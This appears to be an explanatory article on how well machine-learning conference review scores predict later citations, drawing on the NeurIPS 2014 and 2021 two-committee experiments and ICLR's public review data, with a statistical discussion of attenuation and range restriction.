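# Predicting which research papers will become influential, and how well reviewers' judgements track later citations

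## Review scores, citations and how the two are compared

In peer review, researchers judge one another's papers before a journal or conference publishes them. They usually do this within months of a paper's completion, and their judgement affects where the paper appears and often who gets a job or a grant. It takes years to see whether other researchers build on the paper or ignore it. Citations, the references in later papers to earlier ones, are one way to measure this use. Researchers can therefore test how well review scores predict citations by comparing the scores with citation counts some years later. They have done this for machine-learning conferences, for journals in economics and biomedicine, and for research grants. More recently, they have also asked authors and language models to predict citation counts.

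The strength of the correlation between review scores and citations does not by itself show how well reviewers judge papers. It also depends on how the scores are produced, what a citation count measures, and whether either variable is noisy or truncated.

### From submission to decision

Journal editors screen manuscripts before reviewers see them. Skipper (2021), in *Lifting the curtain on editorial decisions*, describes the process at *Nature*, where she is editor in chief. An in-house editor reads the manuscript and rejects it if the claims lack support. Otherwise the editor sends it to two or three outside experts, the authors revise it, often more than once, and the editor makes the decision with the reviewers' reports as advice. *Uptake and outcome of manuscripts in Nature journals* covers some 128,000 submissions to *Nature* and its sister titles, of which editors rejected 79% without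 sending them to reviewers. Any study of reviewers' reports at such journals therefore covers only manuscripts that passed this screening.

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, which handle all their submissions at once on a fixed calendar. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is the most useful to outsiders because it makes its reviews public. According to ICLR's author guidelines for 2027, authors submitted papers by 16 September 2026, saw anonymous reviews on 29 October, and could reply and revise until 11 November. Reviewers then conferred in private with the area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, and authors learn the decision on 9 December. Reviewers do not see authors' names, and authors may not submit the same paper to another venue during the review period.

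ICLR's guide tells reviewers to assess whether a paper's claims hold up, whether its findings are new and whether they matter to the field. Reviewers must then summarise these judgements in a single score. The wording of the scale varies by venue and year. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) includes the ten-point scale that Cortes and Lawrence used in 2014 as program chairs of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. A 10 meant "a seminal paper for the ages", a 6 meant marginally above the acceptance threshold and a 5 meant marginally below it.

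The panel mean, the average of a paper's reviewer scores, influences whether the paper is accepted but does not determine it. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics*, which also cover earlier years, show that ICLR 2025 accepted at least one paper with a mean of 3.7 and rejected at least one with a mean of 7.5.

Submissions to ICLR have grown quickly. ICLR (2026) reports 19,525 valid submissions to that year's conference and 76,139 reviews. Authors withdrew 5,042 papers, which mostly reflects discouraging scores. The conference accepted 5,355, or 27.4% of valid submissions and 39% of the papers that stayed in until a decision. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) counts 40,458 submissions with public ratings for 2027.

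Rejected papers often appear elsewhere. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* draws on a survey about 10,580 published manuscripts. The first journal tried published 64.8% of them, and the rest were submitted to an average of 2.42 journals. Cortes and Lawrence searched for the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found 680, either in other venues or posted online. One of the papers rejected that year introduced knowledge distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a larger one. *Position* (2025), which argues for a "refutations and critiques" track at machine learning conferences, lists that paper among seminal papers that reviewers turned away.

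Rejected papers can still be cited, so reviewers' judgements can be tested on the papers they disliked as well as the ones they liked. But the citation data are incomplete. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, found citation records for 69.8% of 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024. The missing papers may have changed title, appeared somewhere the databases do not cover, or never appeared. There is little reason to think they resemble the ones Wang found.

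### Counting citations

A paper's citation count is the number of later works in a database that list it among their references, so it depends on how complete the database is. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) compares two collections of citation data for the same 123 papers, both cut off 12 months after the same starting point. The earlier collection had missed recent citing works, so 57% of the papers had no citations and the median was 0. In the later collection, 8% had none and the median was 11.

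Citations are also spread very unevenly. Many articles attract few citations while a small number attract many (Thelwall and Wilson, 2015, *Distributions for Cited Articles from Individual Subjects and Years*), a pattern statisticians call heavy-tailed. *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?* (Church, Chandrasekar and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for about 760,000 biomedical papers from 2016 that were cited at least once in the year after publication. Three years after that, the median paper in this group received 3 citations in the year and the average was 6.8. The standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) was 19.8, and with data this uneven, a handful of papers can determine a study's result.

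The usual remedy is to take logarithms. Cortes and Lawrence use log₁₀(1 + citations), adding 1 because the logarithm of 0 is undefined, so uncited papers score 0. Papers with 9, 99 and 999 citations score 1, 2 and 3, so a rise from 9 to 99 counts as much as one from 99 to 999. Citation counts within one field and year often come close to a lognormal distribution, which by definition becomes a bell curve when logged, as *Probability and expected frequency of breakthroughs* (2018) illustrates.

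Other studies convert citation counts to percentiles, so a paper at the 80th percentile has more citations than 80% of the papers from its year or field. Percentiles allow a fair comparison between a paper from 2018 and one from 2023, but a paper with a few hundred citations and one that founded a subfield may both be at the 99th percentile. A method can therefore do well on average percentile and still be useless for finding the few most influential papers.

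Comparisons also need to account for age, since older papers have had longer to collect citations. Wang counts each paper's citations over two years from the conference year, and repeats the analysis with three. The length of the window matters because early and late citations measure somewhat different things. Church and colleagues find that, for 2016 papers in the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics, citations received in 2018 have a correlation of 0.98 with those received in 2019, but 0.76 with those received in 2023. A two-year count mostly reflects a paper's early reception and only partly indicates its standing a decade later.

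### Quality and influence

Quality is how sound, original, clear and important experts judge a paper to be after reading it. Influence is how much later work uses the paper, which citations measure imperfectly. A paper can have either without the other. Church and colleagues point out that nobody cites the last word on a topic, because a paper that settles a question completely leaves little for anyone to follow up. Conversely, NeurIPS told its reviewers in 2014 to expect papers with some flaw, such as too little evaluation, that could still open new directions of research. Reviewers mostly score quality, so comparing their scores with citations tests them on something they were only partly judging. Expert ratings and replication studies show that quality and influence do not always match in practice.

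### What a correlation means for two papers

A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from -1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. Pearson's correlation uses the values themselves, while Spearman's uses only their ranks, which makes it safer for raw citation counts.

The correlation r between review scores and citations can be converted into the chance that, of two papers drawn at random from the pool, the one with the higher review score will have more citations. If both measures follow a bell curve, this chance is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. It is 52% at r = 0.05, hardly better than a coin toss, 56% at 0.2, and 67% at 0.5. Most social scientists would call a correlation of 0.5 strong, but it still means that the higher-scored paper will have fewer citations in about one pair in three.

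Small correlations are more useful for selecting large batches of papers than for comparing two. At r = 0.2, the top tenth of papers by score would average about 0.4 of a standard deviation above the rest in log citations. That helps a conference choosing thousands of papers, but barely helps a committee comparing two candidates by one paper each.

### Noisy scores shrink the correlation

Bornmann and Daniel (2005), in *Selection of research fellowship recipients by committee peer review*, call a selection procedure reliable if different people reach the same or similar conclusions, and say it has predictive validity if it picks the candidates who later turn out best. A reliable procedure may not be valid. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that accept papers according to the length of their reference lists, and would therefore agree perfectly but make the wrong decisions.

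The reliability of review scores is the share of their variation that independent reviewers of the same paper have in common. For ICLR 2023, Arbuzov and colleagues estimate a variance of 0.73 between papers and 2.27 among the reviews of a single paper. Reliability is therefore 0.73 out of 3.00, or 0.24, which is also about the correlation between two reviews of one paper. By 2027 that correlation had fallen to 0.16. Between 2023 and 2025, at least, it fell because the differences between papers shrank while reviewers disagreed as much as before, so disagreement made up a larger share of the variation.

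Averaging reviewers' scores makes them more reliable, because individual quirks partly cancel. For ICLR 2027, Arbuzov and colleagues put the correlation between the mean scores of two separate three-reviewer panels at 0.36. At NeurIPS 2014, where two committees reviewed the same papers, the panels' mean scores correlated at 0.55.

The formula for what such noise does to a forecast goes by the name of attenuation:

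observed r = true r × √(reliability of the scores × reliability of the citations)

Here the "true" r is the correlation between review scores and citations if both were measured without noise. If it is 0.5 and citations are measured perfectly, the score from a single ICLR 2027 review, with reliability 0.16, would have a correlation with citations of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The correlation would be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for the mean of three reviews and about 0.37 for a NeurIPS 2014 panel. Citations are noisy too, because chance affects which papers catch on. If their reliability were 0.8, an illustrative figure, the last two correlations would drop to 0.27 and 0.33.

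An observed correlation of 0.30 is therefore compatible with reviewers' shared opinion being a decent guide to influence. The 0.5 is the relevant number for judging whether experts can recognise influential work at all, but 0.30 is more relevant to an author or a hiring committee, because they must rely on the three reviews that a paper actually got.

### Looking only at the winners shrinks it again

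Many studies have citations only for papers that a journal or conference accepted. Those papers all had fairly high scores, and when scores barely differ they cannot predict much. The name for this is range restriction, and its size follows from a second formula:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

In this formula, r is the correlation over all submissions, r′ is the correlation within the selected group, and u is the standard deviation of scores in the group divided by the standard deviation over all submissions. If r is 0.40 and scores follow a bell curve, u is 0.49 in the top quarter, so r′ = 0.197 / 0.937, or 0.21. Scores vary more in the bottom three quarters, where u is 0.73 and r′ is 0.30. Although the reviewers are equally good in both groups, a reader who saw only the two correlations might well conclude that reviewers can recognise weak papers but not strong ones.

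Real scores behave much like the idealised ones. Every case in the table starts from r = 0.40 and uses the standard deviations that Paper Copilot lists for ICLR.

| Papers examined | u | Correlation to expect |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Top quarter, bell curve | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Bottom three quarters, bell curve | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| ICLR 2025, accepted | 0.68 / 1.25 = 0.54 | 0.23 |
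| ICLR 2025, rejected | 0.92 / 1.25 = 0.74 | 0.31 |
| ICLR 2026, accepted | 0.79 / 1.15 = 0.69 | 0.29 |

The formula assumes that selection depends on the score alone and that the relation between scores and outcomes is a straight line with even scatter. The first assumption usually fails. An area chair who accepts a paper with a mean of 4 presumably saw some quality in it that the scores did not reflect. If that quality also attracts citations, low-scoring accepted papers will be cited more than their scores predict, and the correlation among accepted papers will be lower than the formula gives. The same problem arises with grants. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) found that the few applications funded despite worse scores were not representative of others in that range.

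### Acceptance may itself bring citations

Studying accepted and rejected papers together avoids range restriction, but it makes the effect of acceptance hard to separate from reviewers' foresight. Acceptance puts a paper on a programme that thousands of people read and gives it a respected label. If that alone raises citations, review scores will correlate with later citations even when reviewers cannot predict which papers will be influential, because papers with higher scores are more likely to be accepted.

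*An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) finds a rank correlation of 0.46 between ICLR scores and citation rates across all submissions, but only 0.17 among papers accepted as posters (the ordinary grade of acceptance) and 0.22 among rejected or retracted papers. It attributes most of the difference to exposure at the conference. But scores also vary less within each group than across all submissions, and this range restriction lowers the correlation too. If the spread of scores was roughly similar to that at ICLR 2025, range restriction alone would reduce the correlation from 0.46 to about 0.20 among posters and 0.36 among rejected papers. The estimate for posters is close to the reported correlation, but the estimate for rejected papers is well above it, so exposure probably explains some of the drop, though less than the paper suggests.

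A clean test would require accepting papers at random, which *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) notes is not possible. It adds that authors who expect little interest in a paper may submit it to a less competitive conference, which would be another reason selective venues look influential.

The nearest substitute is a comparison of papers that were published twice. Larivière and Gingras (2009), in *The impact factor's Matthew effect*, found 4,532 pairs of apparently identical papers in journals with different impact factors (the average number of citations to a journal's recent papers). The copies in the higher-impact journals received 11.9 citations on average, and the copies in the lower-impact journals received 6.33. The gap remained after they adjusted for differences between fields, though they found none in mathematics. They matched papers by title, first author and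 number of references, which produces some false pairs, and the two journals' readerships may differ in more than size. Still, the quality of the paper can hardly explain a nearly twofold difference in citations between copies of the same text.

Even brief exposure to a paper can affect whom researchers later cite. *Peer Review and the Diffusion of Ideas* (2025) compares researchers who noticed a journal's invitation to review a manuscript with invited researchers who did not. It relies on the fact that people pay less attention to email sent at weekends, which makes the split between the two groups more or less random. Those who noticed the invitation went on to cite the manuscript's corresponding author 0.029 more times a year, or roughly one extra citation a year for every 35 people.

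## The NeurIPS 2014 experiment: two committees, one set of papers, and citations seven years later

In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the program chairs of NeurIPS, had two committees independently review the same tenth of the conference's submissions. This let them measure the noise in review scores directly and see how many decisions would change with different reviewers. Seven years later they tested how well the scores forecast influence by comparing them with the citations that year's submissions, both accepted and rejected, had received.

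### Two committees and 166 papers

NeurIPS, then abbreviated NIPS, received 1,678 submissions in 2014 and presented 414 of them. Lawrence (2024), in *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*, counts 92 area chairs and 1,474 active reviewers, most of whom took four papers each. For the experiment, he and Cortes drew 170 submissions at random and split the program committee in two. They assigned reviewers to the halves at random, with some manual adjustment so that each half had experts in every area. Both halves reviewed all 170 papers independently. Four papers dropped out, which left 166 with two decisions each.

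| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers, or 25.9%. Before reviewing began, Cortes had forecast 25% and Lawrence 20%. A week before announcing the result, they also asked the public to predict it on SciCast, a forecasting site.

The committees disagreed on a quarter of the papers, but this understates how much they differed over which papers to accept, because most of the papers were rejections, on which agreement comes easily. Committee 1 accepted 43 papers, of which Committee 2 rejected 21. Committee 2 accepted 44, of which Committee 1 rejected 22. So about half of the papers on each committee's list would have missed the conference if the other committee had decided alone. A paper that one committee rejected had about a 17.5% chance of being accepted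 by the other.

Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers by lottery would disagree on 37.5% of them, and each would accept only a quarter of the papers the other accepted. The real committees did clearly better than that. Lawrence adds that any highly selective conference should expect a similar level of disagreement, because small inconsistencies in reviewing can change many decisions when there are few places and many papers are close to the acceptance threshold.

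The estimate is also rough because it rests on only 22 papers that both committees accepted. Lawrence's statistical analysis gives a range of 38% to 64% for the overlap between two such committees. The design had a flaw too, because area chairs, unlike reviewers, knew which papers were duplicates. The committees accepted about 26% of the duplicated papers and 23% of the others. Chance could easily produce that difference, but Lawrence does not rule out that area chairs were slightly kinder to the duplicates.

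John Langford, a machine-learning researcher, gave a higher figure at the time in Communications of the ACM. He estimated that a second committee would reject about 60% of accepted papers, and called the result of the process "mostly arbitrary". He used the 26% disagreement and the acceptance rate of the whole conference, about 22%. If two committees each accept a share p of papers and disagree on a share d, each rejects d/(2p) of the papers the other accepts, which comes to 0.26/0.44, or 59%. But the committees accepted 26% of the duplicated papers, and that rate gives 49.5%, which matches a direct count from the table.

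### The 2021 repeat

NeurIPS ran the experiment again in 2021, when the conference was more than five times larger. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues duplicated 10% of that year's 9,122 submissions and analysed the 882 still under review when authors first saw their reviews (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). This time nobody on the committees knew which papers had been duplicated.

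The results were almost the same as in 2014. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%, compared with the 35.1% expected if papers had been accepted at random. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. The finding that about half the accepted papers would change with a different committee no longer depends on just 22 papers, because this sample is five times the size of the earlier one.

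The committees agreed least about which papers were the best. NeurIPS gives its most promising papers a talk (an "oral") or a short presentation (a "spotlight"). One committee chose 29 papers for these honours and the other chose 25, with only three in common. More than half of the spotlights recommended by either committee were rejected by the other. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that choosing papers to highlight also involves judging how much they would interest a broad audience, which may be more subjective than scoring.

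Some of the disagreement was over close calls. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, an earlier summary of the results by Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, describes a survey of area chairs and senior area chairs who had handled papers with split decisions and could now read the other committee's reviews. In 48% of the responses, the chair considered the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee had been right. The survey covered only 99 of the 203 split papers, and mostly from one side. Authors' behaviour may also have added some disagreement. Some authors told the chairs that they would write a detailed reply only for the copy with the higher scores, and for 50 papers the authors commented on that copy alone.

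The 2021 data also allow a test of a popular explanation for the 2014 result, that reviewers can tell adequate papers from inadequate ones but choose among the adequate ones roughly at random. In *Arbitrariness of peer review*, François (2015) modelled this by assuming that every committee rejects the papers that fail basic standards and accepts each of the rest at random with the same probability. Using Langford's 60%, François estimated that 56% of submissions met the standards and that each of these had a 40% chance of acceptance. If this model were right, a conference could remove nearly all the arbitrariness by accepting about 56% of submissions.

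The coin-toss model has two adjustable numbers, and a table of agreements and disagreements contains only about two numbers to fit, so a good fit means little. A better test is to see what happens when a conference accepts more papers. When the model is fitted to the 2021 results, 46% of submissions meet the standard. If the committees then raised their acceptance rate from 22.7% to 34.4%, only 25% of accepted papers should fail with the other committee. Beygelzimer and colleagues could check this because area chairs had marked the rejected papers they would have accepted had there been room. With those papers added, the figure was 42.7%. A model in which quality varies smoothly and both committees measure it with noise gives about 40%, using the correlation between the committees' scores that year. Quality therefore looks continuous, with reviewers' opinions varying widely at every level,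 and there is no sign of a large pool of interchangeable good papers.

### What "50% subjective" means

The decisions discard most of the information in the scores. To use it, Cortes and Lawrence turned to a model that the conference already relied on for another purpose. Some reviewers are harsher than others, and since 2002 NeurIPS had corrected for this by estimating how far each reviewer's scores tended to sit above or below those of colleagues. *Reviewer Calibration for NIPS* (2014) sets out the version that the conference used in 2014, in which area chairs saw both the original and the corrected scores. The model splits each score into three parts:

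score = paper + reviewer offset + reviewer's own opinion

The "paper" part is the same for everyone who reviews the paper. The reviewer's offset is the same for every paper they review, so it captures harshness or generosity. The remainder is the difference between this reviewer's view of this paper and what the other two parts would predict. In the model, each part follows a bell curve. The parts can be estimated separately because each paper has several reviewers and most reviewers have several papers.

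The fit gave a variance of 1.28 for the paper, 0.24 for the offset and 1.27 for the reviewer's own opinion. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of independent parts add.) The offset is 9% of the total of 2.79, and the other two parts are about 46% each. Once the correction has removed the offset, the reviewer's own opinion makes up 1.27 out of 2.55, or half. This is the 50% of the variation in quality scores that Cortes and Lawrence describe as subjective.

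The shared part of the scores is called "objective quality", but it measures only agreement among reviewers. If every reviewer in 2014 had undervalued the same kind of paper, that prejudice would be counted as objective. The subjective part mixes legitimate differences in expertise and taste with misreadings and haste.

Because the offset is small, correcting for reviewers' harshness barely changed how well the two committees agreed, even though people often blame unlucky rejections on harsh reviewers. Lawrence finds that the committees' mean scores for the duplicated papers correlated at 0.544 before the correction and 0.546 after it.

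### The committees agreed less than the model implies

It is tempting to take the 0.55 between committees as confirmation of the 50%, since the numbers are close. But they describe different things. Under the model, 0.50 is the correlation between two individual reviewers of one paper. Two committees' mean scores should agree more closely than that, because averaging makes them more reliable. With three independent reviewers on each side, the model implies

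1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75

Cortes and Lawrence do not report this figure, but it follows from their variances. The observed correlation of 0.55 is well below it. Sampling error does not explain the gap, because with 166 papers the observed value is compatible with true correlations from about 0.43 to 0.65. The number of reviewers does not explain it either, because the correlation expected under the model would be 0.67 even with only two reviewers per paper on each committee.

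The committees' decisions also suggest, though less firmly, that their scores correlated at closer to 0.55 than 0.75. If each committee accepted its top 26%, they would share nearly two thirds of their accepted papers at a correlation of 0.75, and 52% at 0.55. They actually shared about half, but Lawrence's range of 38% to 64% only just excludes the overlap expected at 0.75.

The most likely cause is the assumption that reviewers on one committee form their opinions independently. Lawrence fits the model to scores dated 6 September 2014. By then, reviewers had read the authors' replies and had the chance to discuss the papers, and the chairs had made preliminary decisions. Suppose three reviewers give a paper 4, 6 and 8, then discuss it and settle on 5, 6 and 7. Their mean is still 6, no closer to what another committee would give, but their scores are closer together. The model treats this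 closer agreement as an effect of the paper rather than of the discussion. It cannot separate the two because Lawrence's code enters the two copies of a duplicated paper as separate submissions.

The 2021 experiment fits this account. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that the two committees' mean scores correlated at 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews and at 0.586 at the end, so discussion hardly brought the committees closer. They do not report how much closer it brought the reviewers within each committee, which would also be needed to settle the matter. Other things could also make the members of a committee alike, such as an area chair who picks reviewers from one school of thought.

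If discussion is the whole explanation, and it didn't change the mean scores, then a correlation of 0.55 between means of three reviewers implies a correlation of only 0.29 between two individual reviewers before discussion. About 70% of the variation in a single reviewer's initial scores would then be personal. The 0.29 is closer to the correlation between reviewers at ICLR, which was 0.24 in 2023. The 2014 experiment's figure of "50% subjective" is therefore probably too low for a single reviewer.

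### Citations after seven years

In 2021, Cortes and Lawrence collected citation counts from Semantic Scholar, a free database of research papers, and compared the logarithms of the counts with the corrected scores. Across all papers, those with higher scores clearly tended to have more citations. Lawrence warns against relying on this because presentation at the conference may itself bring citations, so he and Cortes looked at accepted and rejected papers separately.

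Among the accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations seven years later was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero with about 400 papers. Among the rejected papers that could be traced, it was 0.22.

In 2014, NeurIPS reviewers also gave each paper an impact score and rated their confidence in their own judgement from 1 to 5. Zoubin Ghahramani and Max Welling had introduced the impact score the year before to flag unusual papers that a quality score might undervalue. Reviewers gave a 2 to work different enough from the usual submissions that it might have a major effect on part of the field, and a 1 to incremental work. This is about as close as conference reviewing gets to asking for a forecast of influence. Among accepted papers, both impact and confidence scores tracked citations better than the quality score did, although neither measures a paper's merit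 in the ordinary sense.

| Score | Correlation between the two committees | Correlation with citations, accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Impact | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Confidence | 0.39 | 0.25 |

The committees agreed most about quality, but quality scores predicted citations least well. They agreed much less about impact, as expected for a score with only two values, and this noise must have weakened the score's correlation with citations. Dividing that correlation (0.16) by the square root of the correlation between the committees' impact scores (0.27) gives 0.31 as an estimate for an impact score without noise. The estimate is rough because the 0.27 comes from the duplicated papers, most of which both committees rejected, while the 0.16 comes from accepted papers. Even so, reviewers seem to have had some sense of which papers would be cited often, and their quality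 scores mostly didn't reflect it.

Confidence did best even though a reviewer can be confident that a paper is bad. Lawrence suggests that papers with an elegant idea or a clear explanation make reviewers more confident and also attract more citations. The popularity of the topic may also explain the result. Reviewers had to be very familiar with the relevant literature to choose the top confidence score, and when many reviewers know a topic well, many people are also writing papers on it and citing earlier work. The data cannot separate these explanations. If popularity is the main one, confidence predicts citations without measuring the merits of a particular paper.

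Lawrence repeated the comparison with citation counts from May 2024, nearly ten years after the conference. He presents the results as scatter plots, without stating new correlations, and describes the same pattern as before. He sees very little relation between scores and citations among accepted papers, a slight one among rejected papers, and weak relations for impact and confidence. If high-scoring papers had only been slow to attract citations, some sign of it should have appeared by then.

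One of the rejected papers was very highly cited. Cortes and Lawrence do not name it, but it may be *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, which was rejected that year. Hinton (2015) lists the work as a contribution to a deep learning workshop at the 2014 conference, a less prestigious venue than the main program. According to Quanta Magazine, the rejection discouraged co-author Oriol Vinyals, who turned to other topics. Distillation became widely used only later, when models had grown so large that running them was expensive. Reviewers in the summer of 2014 would have had to foresee that growth to see how much the paper would matter.

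In the same round of reviewing, NeurIPS also accepted two of the most influential papers in the field. NeurIPS (2024) gave its Test of Time awards, for papers from ten years earlier, to the paper that introduced generative adversarial networks (in which one network learns to produce realistic images by training against another that is trained to detect fakes) and to *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, which by then had more than 27,000 citations. The correlation of 0.05 describes ordinary accepted papers and gives little idea of how well reviewers judge exceptional ones like these. It is calculated on log citations, where a paper with 27,000 citations scores 4.4 and a paper with 100 scores 2.0, so one very highly cited paper among several hundred barely changes the result.

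### Whether reviewers recognise only the poor papers

Cortes and Lawrence's evidence is weaker than it looks for their conclusion that the 2014 process was good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones. The contrast between 0.22 and 0.05 does suggest this, and it agrees with what many researchers believe about peer review.

To begin with, 0.22 is not a large correlation: the higher-scored of two rejected papers has more citations only about 57% of the time.

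Range restriction accounts for part of the difference. If scores follow a bell curve and the conference accepted exactly the top quarter, a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers corresponds to 0.30 over all submissions and about 0.15 among the accepted ones. About 0.07 of the 0.17 gap between the two groups would therefore appear at any conference that selects on scores.

The remaining gap of 0.10 could be real or due to chance. Sampling error alone gives the 0.05 a margin of about 0.10 either way, and the 0.22 is uncertain too. Allowing for both, the gap is a little under two standard errors, which is suggestive at best. Area chairs may have lowered the correlation among accepted papers further by accepting good papers despite low scores, which would not make the scores better predictors of citations.

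The two-committee table cannot show that reviewers are better at recognising bad papers than good ones. One committee would reject about 82% of the papers that the other rejected, and would accept only 51% of those the other accepted. But the committees rejected 74% of all papers, so two committees choosing at random at the same rates would agree on 74% of rejections and only 26% of acceptances. For both decisions, the actual agreement was about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. This fraction is always the same for both decisions when papers are either accepted or rejected and the committees have equal acceptance rates.

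Cortes and Lawrence searched for each rejected paper by looking for a similar title with the original contact author among its authors. Of the 680 they found, 427 had appeared at another venue, 177 were only on the preprint server arXiv and 76 were online as files with no venue. Many had done well. AAAI, a large conference on artificial intelligence, published 72 of them, and the machine-learning conferences AISTATS and ICML published 57 and 33. Lawrence notes that the AAAI deadline fell six days after NeurIPS sent out its decisions, so timing partly influenced where authors submitted.

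They never traced the other 584, which is 46% of the rejected papers. If most of these were weak papers that their authors abandoned, they had low scores and no citations, so including them would raise the 0.22 correlation and strengthen the conclusion. But authors probably rewrote some of them and published them under new titles, and a paper that changes so much after a harsh review may end up with more citations than you would expect from its original score. Including those would lower the correlation. A margin of error doesn't account for the missing papers, because it describes only the papers in the sample.

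Among papers accepted to NeurIPS 2014, quality scores had almost no relation to how often the papers were later cited, and this was still true after ten years. These data don't settle whether reviewers are also worse at judging strong papers than weak ones.

### Consistently wrong or inconsistently wrong

Many people took the experiment as proof that NeurIPS should make its reviewing more consistent. Cortes and Lawrence suggest some improvements but warn against removing the subjective element. Their main point is that committees can agree and still be wrong, as two committees would if they both judged papers by the length of their reference lists.

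A more realistic danger is that a conference would achieve consistency by telling reviewers to score only what they can all agree on, such as whether the proofs are right and the experiments complete. NeurIPS reviewers already seem fairly good at judging these things. Lawrence compares a NeurIPS paper to the elaborate knives that Sheffield apprentices used to make to qualify in their trade, which show great skill but are sometimes quite impractical. He thinks the conference's reviewers judge technical skill well and impact badly. The scores partly support his view, since the committees agreed most on the score that was least related to citations. Pushing reviewers further towards agreement could make them better at judging technical skill, which does not predict influence.

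Lawrence also argues that it is "far worse" for a reviewing system to be consistently wrong than inconsistently wrong. If every committee made the same mistakes, some good papers would never be accepted anywhere. When reviewers make different mistakes, a good paper that one committee rejects has a fair chance with the next. Many of the papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014 soon appeared at comparable conferences.

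This is a strong argument for tolerating differences of opinion, but not every kind of inconsistency. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that some of the split decisions in 2021 arose because one committee noticed a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof or earlier work that had already done the same thing. Nobody benefits when a committee misses such problems. Inconsistency also wastes authors' time, and François notes that an arbitrary rejection can hurt a junior researcher more than a senior one. How much subjectivity a conference should keep depends on how much of it comes from real differences in judgement and how much from mistakes, but the calibration model's figure of 1.27 combines the two.

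At least some of the disagreement between reviewers would remain even if they were all perfectly careful. In a survey that accompanied the 2021 experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues asked authors to rank their own submissions by scientific contribution. Co-authors disagreed about which of their joint papers was better roughly a third of the time, even though they had almost certainly read them.

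Cortes and Lawrence therefore direct their main recommendation at employers and universities, which treat a paper at a leading conference as evidence of a researcher's worth. The experiment gives them good reason to put less weight on such papers. If one candidate has a NeurIPS paper and another has a rejection, the difference may well be due to which reviewers each was assigned.

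## ICLR 2017 to 2025: what public scores show about accepted and rejected papers

Cortes and Lawrence studied one year of NeurIPS submissions and did not trace nearly half of the rejected ones. ICLR offers a much larger record because it publishes the scores of every paper it reviews, including those it rejects. Most journals keep these scores private. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2021) explains that ICLR also reveals who wrote the rejected papers once decisions are out. Researchers can therefore look for later versions and count their citations.

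### What the record contains

In *The Review Lottery*, Feilian Huang (2026) counts 36,113 papers and 134,912 reviews for the nine ICLR conferences from 2017 to 2025. ICLR accepted 11,213 of the papers and rejected 17,426, and authors withdrew the other 7,474.

The public scores are final scores, which reviewers settled on after reading the authors' replies and one another's reviews. OpenReview overwrites a score when the reviewer changes it, so earlier scores are lost. Discussion has therefore probably made reviewers look more reliable than they are, as at NeurIPS in 2014. Feilian Huang used the public scores to simulate a two-committee experiment and compared the result with the real experiment at NeurIPS 2021. The simulated committees, each with four reviewers, disagreed on 21.9% of papers. The real committees disagreed on 26.6% of the papers that reached a decision, or 23.0% counting withdrawn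 papers. Making the simulated area chairs somewhat inconsistent raised the simulated figure to 25.7%, so discussion may explain only part of the gap.

The scoring scale has also changed several times. Reviewers could give any whole number from 1 to 10 through 2019 and again in 2021, but in 2020 the only options were 1, 3, 6 and 8. From 2022 to 2025 the options were 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, and for 2026 they were the even numbers from 0 to 10, according to *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026). A 6 therefore means different things in different years, so careful studies compare papers only within a year. With only four options in 2020, about 24% of papers got the same score from all their reviewers, compared with 5% in 2021.

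Withdrawals can also create trends that have little to do with reviewers. By 2025, authors were withdrawing a quarter of all submissions, usually ones heading for rejection, so that year's rejected papers lack many of the weakest submissions. Among papers that reached a decision, Feilian Huang found that disagreement between simulated two-reviewer committees rose by 0.62 percentage points a year. With withdrawn papers included, the rise was 0.21 points a year, which could easily be chance.

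### How closely scores follow citations

Two studies report rank correlations between a paper's mean score and its citations, separately for accepted and rejected papers. *An Open Review of OpenReview*, by Tran and colleagues, covers ICLR 2020. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, by Fan Huang and Hongyu Zhou, covers ICLR 2025 and uses human scores as a baseline for language models, none of which did as well.

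| | Tran and colleagues | Huang and Zhou |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,560 submissions to ICLR 2020 | 126 submissions to ICLR 2025 |
| Citations counted | Per day online, up to 2020 | Over 17 months, up to August 2026 |
| All papers | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Accepted papers | 0.17 (posters only) | 0.43 |
| Rejected papers | 0.22 (with withdrawn papers) | 0.41 |

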